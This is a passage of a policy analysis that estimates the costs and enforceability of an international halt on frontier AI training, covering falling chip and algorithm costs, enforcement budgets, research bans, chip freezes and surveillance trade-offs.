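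How much existing investment would be wasted depends on the kind of halt. Under the MIRI draft, owners would keep earning money from chips that run today's models. Owners of chips meant for training could use them to serve customers instead, but the extra capacity would push prices down. If half of the world's AI hardware lost half its value, the loss would be about $300 billion. Owners would suffer most of that loss early in a halt, because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years.

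### What would the world give up?

The largest cost is the lost value of things that nobody has invented yet, which makes it the hardest to estimate. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up some benefits of more capable AI and would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they think the risk of extinction justifies this.

In a paper described by the newsletter Import AI, economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada put the American "AI economy" at about $250 billion in 2025. They estimate that it is growing by about 2,600 per cent a year after adjusting for quality. Most of that growth presumably comes from better and cheaper models. A halt would let people keep the $250 billion but would stop much of the improvement.

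Forecasts of what AI will add to the economy vary widely. The US Congressional Budget Office expects it to raise yearly productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points over the coming decade, which would leave American output about 1 per cent higher by the end, or roughly $310 billion a year. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that generative AI could raise world output by 7 per cent over ten years, and 7 per cent of world output is now more than $8 trillion a year. Kokotajlo thinks automating the whole economy would be worth around $40 trillion a year.

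Supporters of restraint reply that much of this value doesn't require more capable models. Kokotajlo expects that AI frozen at its 2026 abilities would still transform society as much as the internet did over 20 years, as businesses learned to use it. Under *Plan A*, which slows AI without freezing it, he expects the economy to roughly double every year at its fastest. If so, the slowdown would cost little by ordinary standards, though it would still cost something compared with going faster. The MIRI draft would cost much more, since it could stop general-purpose AI from improving for decades.

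Whether that is worth it depends mainly on how dangerous AI is. Suppose a halt lasts ten years and the world loses the entire gain in the Goldman Sachs forecast, which would otherwise have arrived evenly over the decade. The total loss would be about $42 trillion. At $1 million per life, far less than American regulators use, eight billion lives are worth $8,000 trillion. The halt would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about half a percentage point.

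If AI would otherwise have automated everything at once, the halt would cost $40 trillion a year, or $400 trillion over ten years, and would have to lower the chance of extinction by five percentage points to be worthwhile. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the risk from AI at around 10 per cent. A risk that high would justify the halt in both cases if the halt removed most of it. For someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent, the halt would be worthwhile only in the Goldman Sachs case.

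The calculation leaves out considerations both for and against a halt. More capable AI might have cured diseases during those ten years, so the deaths of people waiting for those cures count against a halt. But extinction would also prevent all future generations from being born, which many people think is far worse than the deaths of those alive today. A halt might also only postpone the danger, in which case the world would have paid for ten years of delay and would then face the same risk.

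## How does the task grow as chips and algorithms get cheaper?

The middle budget of $6.5 billion pays for one year of enforcement when a rogue actor needs $3.7 billion worth of chips to repeat the Grok 4 run in 100 days. That price is falling, and how long enforcers can keep up depends mostly on how fast chips and algorithms improve. Researchers disagree widely about how fast algorithms improve.

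Suppose that training an AI to a given level of capability takes C0 operations today, and that algorithms improve by a factor of a each year. After t years, reaching the same capability takes C0/a^t operations. If a dollar also buys h times as much computation each year, the cost of the chips needed falls from M0 dollars today to M0/(a × h)^t. With a at 3 and h at 1.5, that cost falls 4.5-fold a year, so the chips for a run that matches Grok 4 would cost about $2 million after five years.

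### How fast is each cost falling?

Chip prices are easier to measure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation a dollar buys has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, after inflation. Computation per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 but is roughly 200 times as powerful, so computation per dollar also grew about 1.5-fold a year over those nine years. Scher and Thiergart use a lower figure, 1.3-fold a year.

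Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year. Most people cite a 2024 study by Epoch AI researchers of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance fell threefold a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 64, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition, they attributed a similar rate, about threefold a year, to algorithms.

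Other researchers get higher estimates from newer models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale, which lets them compare models that nobody has tested on the same questions. Their main method gives an estimate of sixfold a year, and two other methods applied to similar data give tenfold and twentyfold.

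The highest estimate comes from Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each of several capability levels, Scher found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average, but individual lines ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. One critic suspected that two wastefully trained models had produced the result. Scher removed them and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic still thinks the method overestimates progress, partly because developers tune newer models to do well on benchmarks. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

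These researchers disagree partly because they are measuring different things. The 2024 study covers pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, but not the later training that has recently produced large gains in reasoning. Scher measures how quickly others catch up with a capability somebody has already reached. Catching up is easier than getting there first because a developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's performance with 3 per cent of the compute.

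A rogue actor would be catching up, so the higher estimates are probably the relevant ones when a ban begins. They would be less relevant later, because if nobody else trained better models, the rogue would have only the existing ones to learn from.

The statistics are also weak. The 2024 study assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and without that assumption the estimated rate might be as much as nine times lower. Anson Ho, who worked on that study and wrote Epoch AI's review, now guesses that the rate is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. But Ho finds that number suspicious. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year the newer model should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two do not look that different.

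### Gains that appear only at large scale

One explanation is that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the design behind today's language models, and compared them with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a low standard of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

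These trends give a 352-fold advantage when extended to the large training runs of 2023. Developers also learned to balance the size of a model against the amount of data, which gave another 3.7-fold gain at that scale. Including smaller improvements, the total gain from 2012 to 2023 is 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. For a tiny run of 10^16 operations, the total gain may be only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year, which is slower than the improvement in chips.

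Patel and Han found slow progress at small scale too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), they combined each year's published training methods with each year's public data, from 2019 to 2025, in runs of up to 10^19 operations. Efficiency improved only 1.57-fold a year. Over the whole period, better data contributed a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain.

A small rogue project can still benefit from better algorithms. The largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, sixteen H100s, is big by the standards of these experiments. At half their peak speed, the chips perform 10^19 operations in 21 minutes. In a year they perform 2.5×10^23, about 20 times as many as in the run for which Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3,360-fold gain.

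The switch from LSTMs to transformers was a one-time gain, which is encouraging for enforcers. If much of the measured algorithmic progress came from two changes whose benefits grew as companies built larger models, progress might slow sharply once large training runs stopped. Researchers would also struggle to discover a method that works only above 10^24 FLOP if they could not train at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

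The evidence for this is thin, because the LSTM measurements come only from runs below about 10^17 operations and the line was extended across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI points out that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data can also drive progress.

### Sixteen chips

At half their peak speed, sixteen H100s perform 8×10^15 operations a second. They would need 6.25×10^10 seconds, or about 1,980 years, to repeat the Grok 4 training run of 5×10^26 FLOP. The table shows how many years algorithms would have to keep improving before the same chips could do it in one year, calculated as ln(1,980)/ln(a), where a is the factor by which algorithms improve each year.

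| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Basis for the rate | Years until 16 H100s can repeat the run in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | Illustration of very slow progress | 42 |
| 1.3-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, tiny runs | 29 |
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han, small runs | 17 |
| 3-fold | The 2024 study | 7 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 3.3 |
| 60-fold | Scher's highest estimate | 1.9 |

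Better chips let more people afford the cluster, but they don't change these dates, because the draft sets its limit in H100-equivalents. If the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold a year, what cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost $2,500 after about 13 years. That is the price of a top gaming card, so an ordinary hobbyist's computer would then exceed the limit.

The calculation counts only operations, but a training run also needs memory. Sixteen H100s have barely enough memory to run a leading open model, and training one takes several times as much. The rogue would need a smaller model with the same abilities, which better algorithms might make possible. However, 8-bit arithmetic could halve the 1,980 years. That would bring the date forward by less than eight months if efficiency improves threefold a year, and by almost four years if it improves 1.2-fold a year.

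Reaching one year on this table would give the owner of the chips a copy of a 2025 model, not an AGI. People can already download something better. According to Epoch AI, the best models with public weights have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The Grok 4 run is useful here only as a reference point. If AGI takes 1,000 times as much compute with today's methods, the dates will be six years later with threefold yearly gains and 26 years later with 1.3-fold gains. If it takes less compute than Grok 4 did, the dates will be earlier.

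### What cheaper training does to the enforcers

At today's prices, few organisations other than states and large companies can afford the chips for a 100-day run. If the cost fell 4.5-fold a year, a small company could afford them after five years and almost anyone after ten, when they would cost about $1,200. If algorithms improved 1.3-fold a year and chips 1.1-fold, the chips would still cost about $100 million after ten years, about $3 million after 20 and about $2,300 after 40.

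The number of attempts would rise even if most of the newcomers were harmless. Suppose 50 organisations can afford the run today and each has a 1 per cent chance of trying in a given year. Enforcers would face one attempt every two years on average. If 50,000 could afford it and only one in 1,000 tried each year, they would face 50 a year. Even if enforcers found 93 per cent of projects within five years, as in the earlier example with five independent methods, three or four of each year's 50 would still be undetected after that time.

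Smaller projects are also harder to find. If the computing needed falls threefold a year, then in just over two years a 100-day run would need fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents, too few for satellites to find reliably. If it falls 1.3-fold a year, that would take nine years. Enforcers would then depend more on sales records and informers, but a cluster of sixteen chips may need only two people to run it. If each has the one in 1,000 chance of exposing the project in a year used earlier, enforcers have a 0.2 per cent chance of learning about it from them that year.

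False alarms would become a much bigger problem. A check that wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent sites would produce 10,000 false alarms among a million sites. If only ten of the million were guilty, about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. A second, equally accurate check would still leave 100 innocent owners under suspicion, many of them people with a computer at home.

### The budget in years 10, 20 and 40

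The budget below starts from the middle case of $6.5 billion and adds the cost of checking small owners. It assumes that enforcers ignore a cluster only if it has at most 16 H100-equivalents and would need more than ten years to repeat the Grok 4 run. Today the ten-year test alone would allow about 3,200 H100s, far more than the limit of 16. If that number falls by a factor of 3 each year, it reaches 16 in about five years, and enforcers then have to lower the limit. If it falls by a factor of 1.3 each year, that takes 20 years.

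The number of owners comes from the earlier rule of thumb, which gives about 180,000 clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and ten times as many for every tenfold reduction in the limit. Better chips have the same effect as a lower limit, because the same money buys a larger cluster. Each additional owner takes 40 hours of staff time a year, which costs about $5,700. The rest of the budget stays the same, and there is no inflation.

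| Yearly improvement | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 40 | Budget passes $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms 1.2-fold, chips frozen | $6.5 billion | $6.5 billion | $13 billion | Year 54 |
| Algorithms 1.3-fold, chips 1.1-fold | $8 billion | $12 billion | Over $1 trillion | Year 27 |
| Algorithms 1.57-fold, chips 1.3-fold | $20 billion | Over $1 trillion | Over $1 trillion | Year 14 |
| Algorithms 3-fold, chips 1.49-fold | Over $1 trillion | Over $1 trillion | Over $1 trillion | Year 7 |

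A budget of $100 billion is about what the United States spends on intelligence each year. Two determined superpowers could pay it, but the money would have to cover about 370,000 extra inspectors and more than 16 million owners. In all four rows, the budget passes $100 billion around the time a top gaming computer, which today is roughly a fifth as fast as an H100, could repeat the run in ten years. Enforcers would then be inspecting people's homes. Barnett thinks that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible once a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

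The exact sums are unreliable beyond that point, because the rule for counting owners was a guess about data centres and could be badly wrong for home computers. But the dates are not very sensitive to the cost of each check, because the total cost grows exponentially. If software cut each check from 40 hours to one, the budget would pass $100 billion less than three years later in the fastest case, and about ten years later if algorithms improved 1.3-fold and chips 1.1-fold a year.

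The budget also assumes that enforcement has worked so far. It would no longer hold if somebody trained a dangerous model and its weights got out. Epoch AI found that anyone with a gaming card costing less than $2,500 can run models that match the best of six to 12 months earlier, though the real gap may be longer because small models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks. If that pattern held, consumer machines might be able to run something as capable as the dangerous model about a year later, whatever it cost to train.

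### Who gains from cheaper computing?

Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* summarises an argument by Pilz, Heim and Brown that the falling cost of training has two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford a given capability. For example, training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better AI, so those who spend the most also advance, and they stay ahead as small actors reach their earlier level.

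If everyone has the same chips and methods and keeps spending at the same rate, the follower's delay in years is ln(B/b)/ln(a × h), where B is the leader's spending and b is the follower's. When costs fall 4.5-fold a year (a × h = 4.5), a leader who spends 1,000 times as much stays 4.6 years ahead. In practice, the delay could grow, because the largest developers have increased their spending faster than others and can keep their best methods secret. It could also shrink if their models approach the maximum useful performance, or disappear if these developers publish their models' weights.

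Heim and Pilz see the delay as a critical period for governments to prepare. Leading developers would find a dangerous capability first, warn the government and use their better models to build defences. For instance, an advanced model might find flaws in software before weaker models can exploit them. Heim and Pilz accept that this may fail in areas such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

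A strict ban removes the performance effect for everyone who obeys it. Under the MIRI draft, lawful developers stop at their current level while the cost of reaching that level keeps falling. A rogue who was 4.6 years behind would catch up in 4.6 years and then overtake them. Gan's model gives a similar result for two rival states. Cheaper computing would still help enforcers by letting them run more copies of permitted AI to read sales records and satellite images, but rogues could use the same AI to plan and disguise their purchases.

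*Plan A* keeps more of the leaders' advantage, because lawful projects continue to improve and have far more compute than any hidden one. But it also brings the leaders closer to the systems that everyone fears. Their lead is useful against a criminal with a capable AI tool, because a better tool may defeat it, but if the danger is an AI that nobody can control, the leaders would be the first to encounter it. Heim and Pilz recommend that governments prepare early to restrict access to compute if models might become inherently uncontrollable.

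A coalition might allow one closely supervised project to stay slightly ahead of any plausible rogue, to gain the advantage of leading. It would then need to know how far the rogues had got, and to keep raising the limit on its own project as costs fell. The project would also create weights that somebody could steal.

### Will the trends slow down by themselves?

Exponential growth in computing power cannot last for ever, and there are already some signs that it is slowing. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The cost of training a leading model is rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost would be more than 500 times higher in five years, which no company could afford without enormous revenue. If algorithms improve mainly because training runs get larger, their progress should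 slow too.

Data could also run short. A forum post, *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, predicts slower progress than people expect once developers have to build new chip factories and run out of data, around 2028 to 2031. Patel and Han point out that most of the improvements they measured came from filtering the same stock of web pages, and developers can only filter it so far. But they see no particular reason to think that progress is about to stall, and they did not test data written by AI. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow AI progress but not stop it from accelerating.

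Research may get harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could overcome this with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. One condition is that doubling all the research done so far more than doubles efficiency, the amount of research an AI produces per unit of compute. Progress then speeds up, but it slows down if efficiency less than doubles.

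In symbols, λη/β must exceed 1. Here η is how strongly better technology raises efficiency, β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Tadepalli estimates the ratio at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. AI must also learn to do a growing share of the research tasks, or the tasks left to humans will limit the pace of progress, but this second condition looks easier to meet. Progress accelerated without limit in 49 per cent of the simulations.

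If chips were frozen but people could still use AI for research, the odds that algorithmic progress would speed up rather than slow down are close to even. The model behind this estimate leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, which could hold progress back. A July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, adds that millions of automated researchers might be limited by how well they can divide their work and recombine the results. But much of the progress in data came from testing different filters, which automated researchers could probably do quickly.

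Even if algorithms and chips eventually stop improving, they may not stop soon enough to help enforcers. If algorithms improve only another 1,000-fold and chips another 100-fold, sixteen H100-equivalents could repeat the Grok 4 run in two years, and the chips for a 100-day run would cost $37,000.

The human brain is some evidence that algorithms could become much more efficient. If it performs about 10^15 operations a second, as some estimates suggest, a 30-year-old's brain has performed about 10^24. This equals the training limit in the MIRI draft, which sixteen H100s could reach in four years. The comparison leaves out whatever evolution contributed before birth, and nobody knows how to write an algorithm that learns as efficiently as the brain. But if such an algorithm exists, a rogue actor could train an AGI on a cluster small enough to escape registration under the current threshold.

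## Can the fall in costs be slowed, and at what price?

If governments respond to cheaper training only by registering smaller and smaller clusters, they will end up inspecting people's homes. They could instead try to slow the fall in costs by limiting research into better training methods and chips, or by limiting how many chips people can buy.

Governments would have to slow algorithmic progress a lot to gain much time. If algorithms improve threefold a year, then after about seven years sixteen H100s could repeat the Grok 4 training run in a year. Halving the number of efficiency doublings per year would delay that to year 14. To delay it to year 20, governments would have to prevent 65 per cent of the doublings, and to delay it to year 40, 83 per cent. If algorithms would otherwise improve tenfold a year, those figures rise to 84 and 92 per cent.

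### What would researchers have to stop doing?

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways of spreading training over many sites that would help people avoid monitoring
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- better design of AI chips

An office in the coalition's technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Member states would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal. The office could extend the rules to other approaches to AI, such as designs modelled on the brain, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

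Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is necessary here partly because progress sometimes comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of progress at the usual rate. Enforcers can prepare for a steady trend but might get no warning of a jump. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

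General methods would be hard to separate from applications. The transformer's inventors tested it mainly on machine translation, so an official who read their paper in 2017 might well have classed the work as an application. The draft gives researchers a secure way to report a restricted discovery made by accident, but they would have to recognise what they had found and then give up the credit for it.

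### Enforcing a ban on ideas

Officials could start by restricting publication and funding. Most researchers want a legal job and recognition from their colleagues, so a ban that closed conferences and stopped salaries would probably end most of the work without raids.

Officials would find the rest through the interviews, informers and resident auditors already in the budget. When foreign officials interview a researcher, the researcher's home government could sit in to prevent misconduct. An unapproved method in the code of a medium-sized training run would also suggest that somebody had done restricted research. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* recommends faster development of lie detectors and of AI auditors that could check a project without revealing its secrets, though it acknowledges that lie detectors have downsides.

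These methods work best against large teams. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI. Barnett adds that researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and that a state may keep inspectors out of its classified programmes even if none of them involves AI.

The United States has tried to control ideas before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. In 1979 the government got a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the doctrine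 violates the right to free speech.

Somebody who learns a nuclear secret still needs plutonium or enriched uranium to build a weapon. Encryption is a closer comparison to AI, because anyone with a computer can use a good method. Until 1996 the American government classed strong encryption as a military item and restricted its export. It has also put secrecy orders on hundreds of patent applications related to cryptography, but strong encryption still spread around the world.

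Scientists may be more willing to obey limits they helped write. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. But they expected most of their field to continue, whereas many AI researchers would have to give up the work they trained for.

### How much would a ban slow algorithms?

The limits on computing power would by themselves stop some research, though perhaps not enough. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing power used to develop each one. About half would have been possible with only eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no computation, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics.

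The transformer experiments took about 4×10^19 operations, which sixteen H100s could perform in 83 minutes at half their peak speed. A cap on hardware would have been more of an obstacle to ZeRO, a method of dividing a model's memory among many chips. Its developers used little total computation but needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s at once.

Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes a similar argument, citing DeepSeek, which trained a nearly frontier-level model despite restrictions on its hardware. Barnett's catalogue probably understates the computing power involved, since it leaves out failed experiments and much of the later large-scale testing. It also leaves out the closed models of companies such as OpenAI and Google.

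The computation used to develop a typical innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median innovation would require 10^24 operations by 2028, the level at which the MIRI draft bans training. This growth would help enforcers if it occurred because researchers were running out of ideas they could test with little computation. But researchers may have run bigger experiments only because they had more chips.

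*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the same doubt about Gundlach and colleagues' finding that many gains appear only at large scale. Developers may have found methods that suit huge training runs because they were building ever larger models. If so, researchers restricted to small clusters would look for methods that suit small clusters, which are the methods a rogue actor needs.

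Much of the slowdown would therefore have to come from the ban on research. Suppose that nine-tenths of researchers quit, and that progress is proportional to the square root of their number, because researchers often duplicate one another's work. Progress would then slow by 68 per cent. In the threefold case, sixteen H100s could repeat the Grok 4 run in about year 22. On these illustrative numbers, even a very successful ban might not last 40 years.

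AI systems make the fall in costs harder to slow. They already do a growing share of AI research, and Barnett warns that limits on human researchers would be far less effective if AI could replace them. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the development of superintelligence much, but models have improved a lot since then. Under *Plan A*, AI systems released to the public would be deliberately bad at AI research. That might work for models that companies run on their own servers, but it would not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

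A shortage of chips might still limit automated researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example in which capability equals training compute (T) multiplied by algorithm quality (A), but improvements in A stop helping once A reaches T. Capability then stalls at T² until somebody adds more chips. If real algorithms behaved like that, limits on compute would hold back even a brilliant automated researcher, but those limits would not do so if the best undiscovered methods need little compute.

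### Freezing chips

Governments could enforce a freeze on chip design more easily than a ban on algorithms, because a new design is no use until one of a few factories makes it. A freeze would also help enforcers find hidden sites by their electricity use, because more efficient chips would need less power for the same work.

The value of a freeze depends on how fast algorithms improve. The chips needed to repeat the Grok 4 run in 100 days now cost $3.7 billion. The table shows how long it would take for that cost to fall to $1 million.

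| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Chips improve 1.49-fold a year | Chips frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 1.57-fold | 10 years | 18 years |
| 1.3-fold | 12 years | 31 years |
| 1.1-fold | 17 years | 86 years |

Freezing chips gains only two years of delay if algorithms improve quickly, but 19 years if governments have already slowed algorithmic improvement to 1.3-fold a year. Slowing algorithms without freezing chips also gains little, so a government that wants decades of delay needs to do both.

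The last column is somewhat optimistic because prices could fall even if designs did not change. Factories might become more efficient, or Nvidia might have to accept smaller profits. The MIRI draft allows a production cap, which would tend to keep prices up because it would leave room only for replacements and modest growth. *Plan A* would also limit the growth of computing power, but through tradable permits. Rodriguez and Cox report that the proceeds would fund a citizens' dividend.

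A freeze would also be expensive for lawful users, such as hospitals and businesses running permitted AI. Without it, the computation they could buy with a dollar would grow 54-fold in ten years, at a rate of 1.49-fold a year.

Restricting chip improvements might also affect other products. Officials can recognise current AI chips by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and their special circuits for multiplying matrices, so they could ban better designs for those chips without affecting phones. Manufacturing is harder to separate because manufacturers use some of the same processes for AI chips and phone chips. A broad ban on better manufacturing would also hold back phones, while a narrow one would let AI chip makers benefit from advances intended for phones.

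### Phones and laptops

Freezing AI chips would not be enough if ordinary devices became numerous or powerful enough to replace them. *Plan A* puts the number of phones and computers needed for a frontier training run at 5 to 10 per cent of today's total. If production were heading for about twice current levels, somebody might be able to gather that many without attracting attention. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s, according to Astral Codex Ten, or sooner if AI caused an economic boom.

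Governments could then limit production with a cap-and-trade system, in which manufacturers would buy and sell permits to make devices. This would work much like a tax on buyers, who would not need a licence to own a laptop. Governments could also require manufacturers to redesign their chips to be unable to train AI, and exempt those chips from the cap.

The redesign would have to survive determined attempts to defeat it. In 2021 Nvidia began selling gaming cards with a built-in limit on cryptocurrency mining, and by May 2022 miners had software that removed the limit. Blocking AI training without harming other uses would be harder than blocking mining, because games and photo editing now use similar calculations. Devices sold before the redesign would also keep working for years.

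A tenfold gain in training efficiency from better algorithms would reduce the share of devices needed for training to between 0.5 and 1 per cent. A limit based on twice today's production would then be far too loose.

### Ordinary regulation or surveillance?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks critics exaggerate the threat that *Plan A* poses to freedom. He compares its chip rules with those for controlled medicines and argues that people already accept much closer surveillance. For example, banks watch for suspicious payments, and OpenAI staff considered reporting a ChatGPT user to the police months before that person killed eight people in Canada. In his view, the actual losses of freedom would be stricter regulation of chip makers, a temporary tax on consumer devices and an end to new open-weight models.

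One reader of the blog was less worried about laptops than about powerful second-hand servers run at home. The reader also feared hardware locks that would control what owners could do with their own machines. The redesign in *Plan A* would be such a lock, though it would apply to only one use.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a more serious objection, about surveillance. Under *Plan A*, governments could physically read the traffic in data centres that run AI. If people came to use AI for business, engineering and politics, governments could monitor nearly everything important that they did. *Plan A* does provide for some AI services that keep no record of what users ask. But according to the critique, it guarantees this privacy for only 100,000 H100-equivalents, gives partial privacy to 100 million, and allows up to 100 billion with none, so only about a millionth of the total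 would be fully private.

A member of the AI Futures Project replied that *Plan A* would still work with much more private computing and without the ban on open-weight models. They added that surveillance would probably be worse under most of the alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would control the best AI. Another commenter doubted that governments would choose the private version, arguing that for any plan that spreads power widely, there is a similar one without the safeguards, and the governments negotiating the deal would prefer it.

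The comparison with medicines does not seem to answer that objection. A pharmacist's records show who bought Xanax, but a record of somebody's conversations with an AI might show what they believe and plan to do. Governments would need to make the privacy rules as hard to abandon as the chip controls, and *Plan A* does not explain how.

Alexander's comparison also does not cover the MIRI draft's limits on what people may research and publish. In the United States, a ban on publishing a mathematical method would face a constitutional challenge, and in 1996 a federal court in California held that source code is speech. Governments could also abuse a vague ban. An official could silence a critic of the agreement by classifying the critic's work as restricted, and outsiders could not check the decision without seeing the work.

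Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the agreement they propose, so they recommend narrow powers, shared international control and as much transparency as possible. They also argue that the current path is more dangerous, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That is a good reply to people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt it would be giving up freedom to prevent something that might never happen.

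### Publish everything, or stop the research?

*Plan A* is nearly at the opposite extreme from the MIRI draft. It would make almost all frontier AI research public, including code and experiments, but keep model weights secret. The two governments would review researchers' work and ban whatever they agreed was too dangerous.

If all AI research were public, rules would be easier to write and enforce. The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose writer evaluates AI risks at the nonprofit METR, reports that companies currently answer METR's questions through lawyers and remove whatever they do not want published. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knows of an unlocked door. With public research, rival companies could spot violations themselves. They would also have less reason to race for better algorithms, because everyone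 would get them at once. But companies would lose extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

A covert project would get the research too. In *Plan A*, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Experts around the world argue about it, and the American and Chinese presidents eventually agree to a ban. By then any covert project could have read the early results.

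The AI Futures Project very roughly estimates that 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects if research were fully open, 47 per cent if researchers worked inside secure sites but could go home, and 14 per cent if they could neither leave nor communicate with outsiders. If lawful developers made their algorithms about 1,000 times as efficient, which is ten doublings, a covert project would get 6.7 of those doublings (about a 100-fold gain) with open research and 1.4 (a 2.6-fold gain) with the strictest secrecy.

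But if the two governments held lawful developers to three doublings, a covert project would get only about a fourfold gain even from fully open research. *Plan A* would therefore limit algorithmic progress and rely on larger training runs, which a covert project cannot afford to copy. The plan would also encourage improvements that are hard to pass on, such as huge collections of training exercises or software designed for particular hardware.

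One critic would rather restrict publication, give researchers security clearances and station American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. That could keep a dangerous method from criminals and small companies, but both governments would know the method, and either could use it secretly. Secrecy may also only delay smaller groups. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) finds that small developers would take longer to catch up if leading companies kept their discoveries secret, but would still catch up eventually unless shared progress fell to zero.

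Under the MIRI draft, a covert project would get less help, because lawful researchers would not be making the discoveries. It would have to rely on old publications and its own staff. But enforcers would know less about what it might achieve. If a covert team found a way to train a dangerous AI with a hundredth of the compute, nobody outside would know that the legal limits were now much too high. The coalition could ask a few trusted researchers to look for such methods, but their results might leak.

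How much secrecy is worth having therefore depends on how long an agreement has to last. Astral Codex Ten says governments could slow the fall in costs with some cheap measures, but stopping it entirely might require authoritarian-seeming measures or slower economic growth. *Plan A* avoids this by trying to solve alignment before a university could train dangerous AI on its own computers. The MIRI draft sets no such deadline, so its limits on research would have to hold until alignment is solved.

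## What would keep enforcement working for twenty or forty years?

Everyone who enforces a halt, from the technician who reads the power meters to the leader who might order an airstrike, would need a reason to keep doing the job properly for decades while nothing terrible happened. An inspector who started at 25, in the first year of a 40-year halt, would retire as it ended and might never have found an illegal training run. The United States would hold ten presidential elections in that time.

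A salary, a pension and an attentive supervisor would probably be enough to keep most enforcement staff doing their jobs. American officials have inspected meat plants since 1906 without any unusual sense of mission. But bad meat makes some people ill every year, so voters remember why the inspectors are there. If a halt on superintelligence worked, voters would have no such reminder, and many people might conclude that the danger had never been real.

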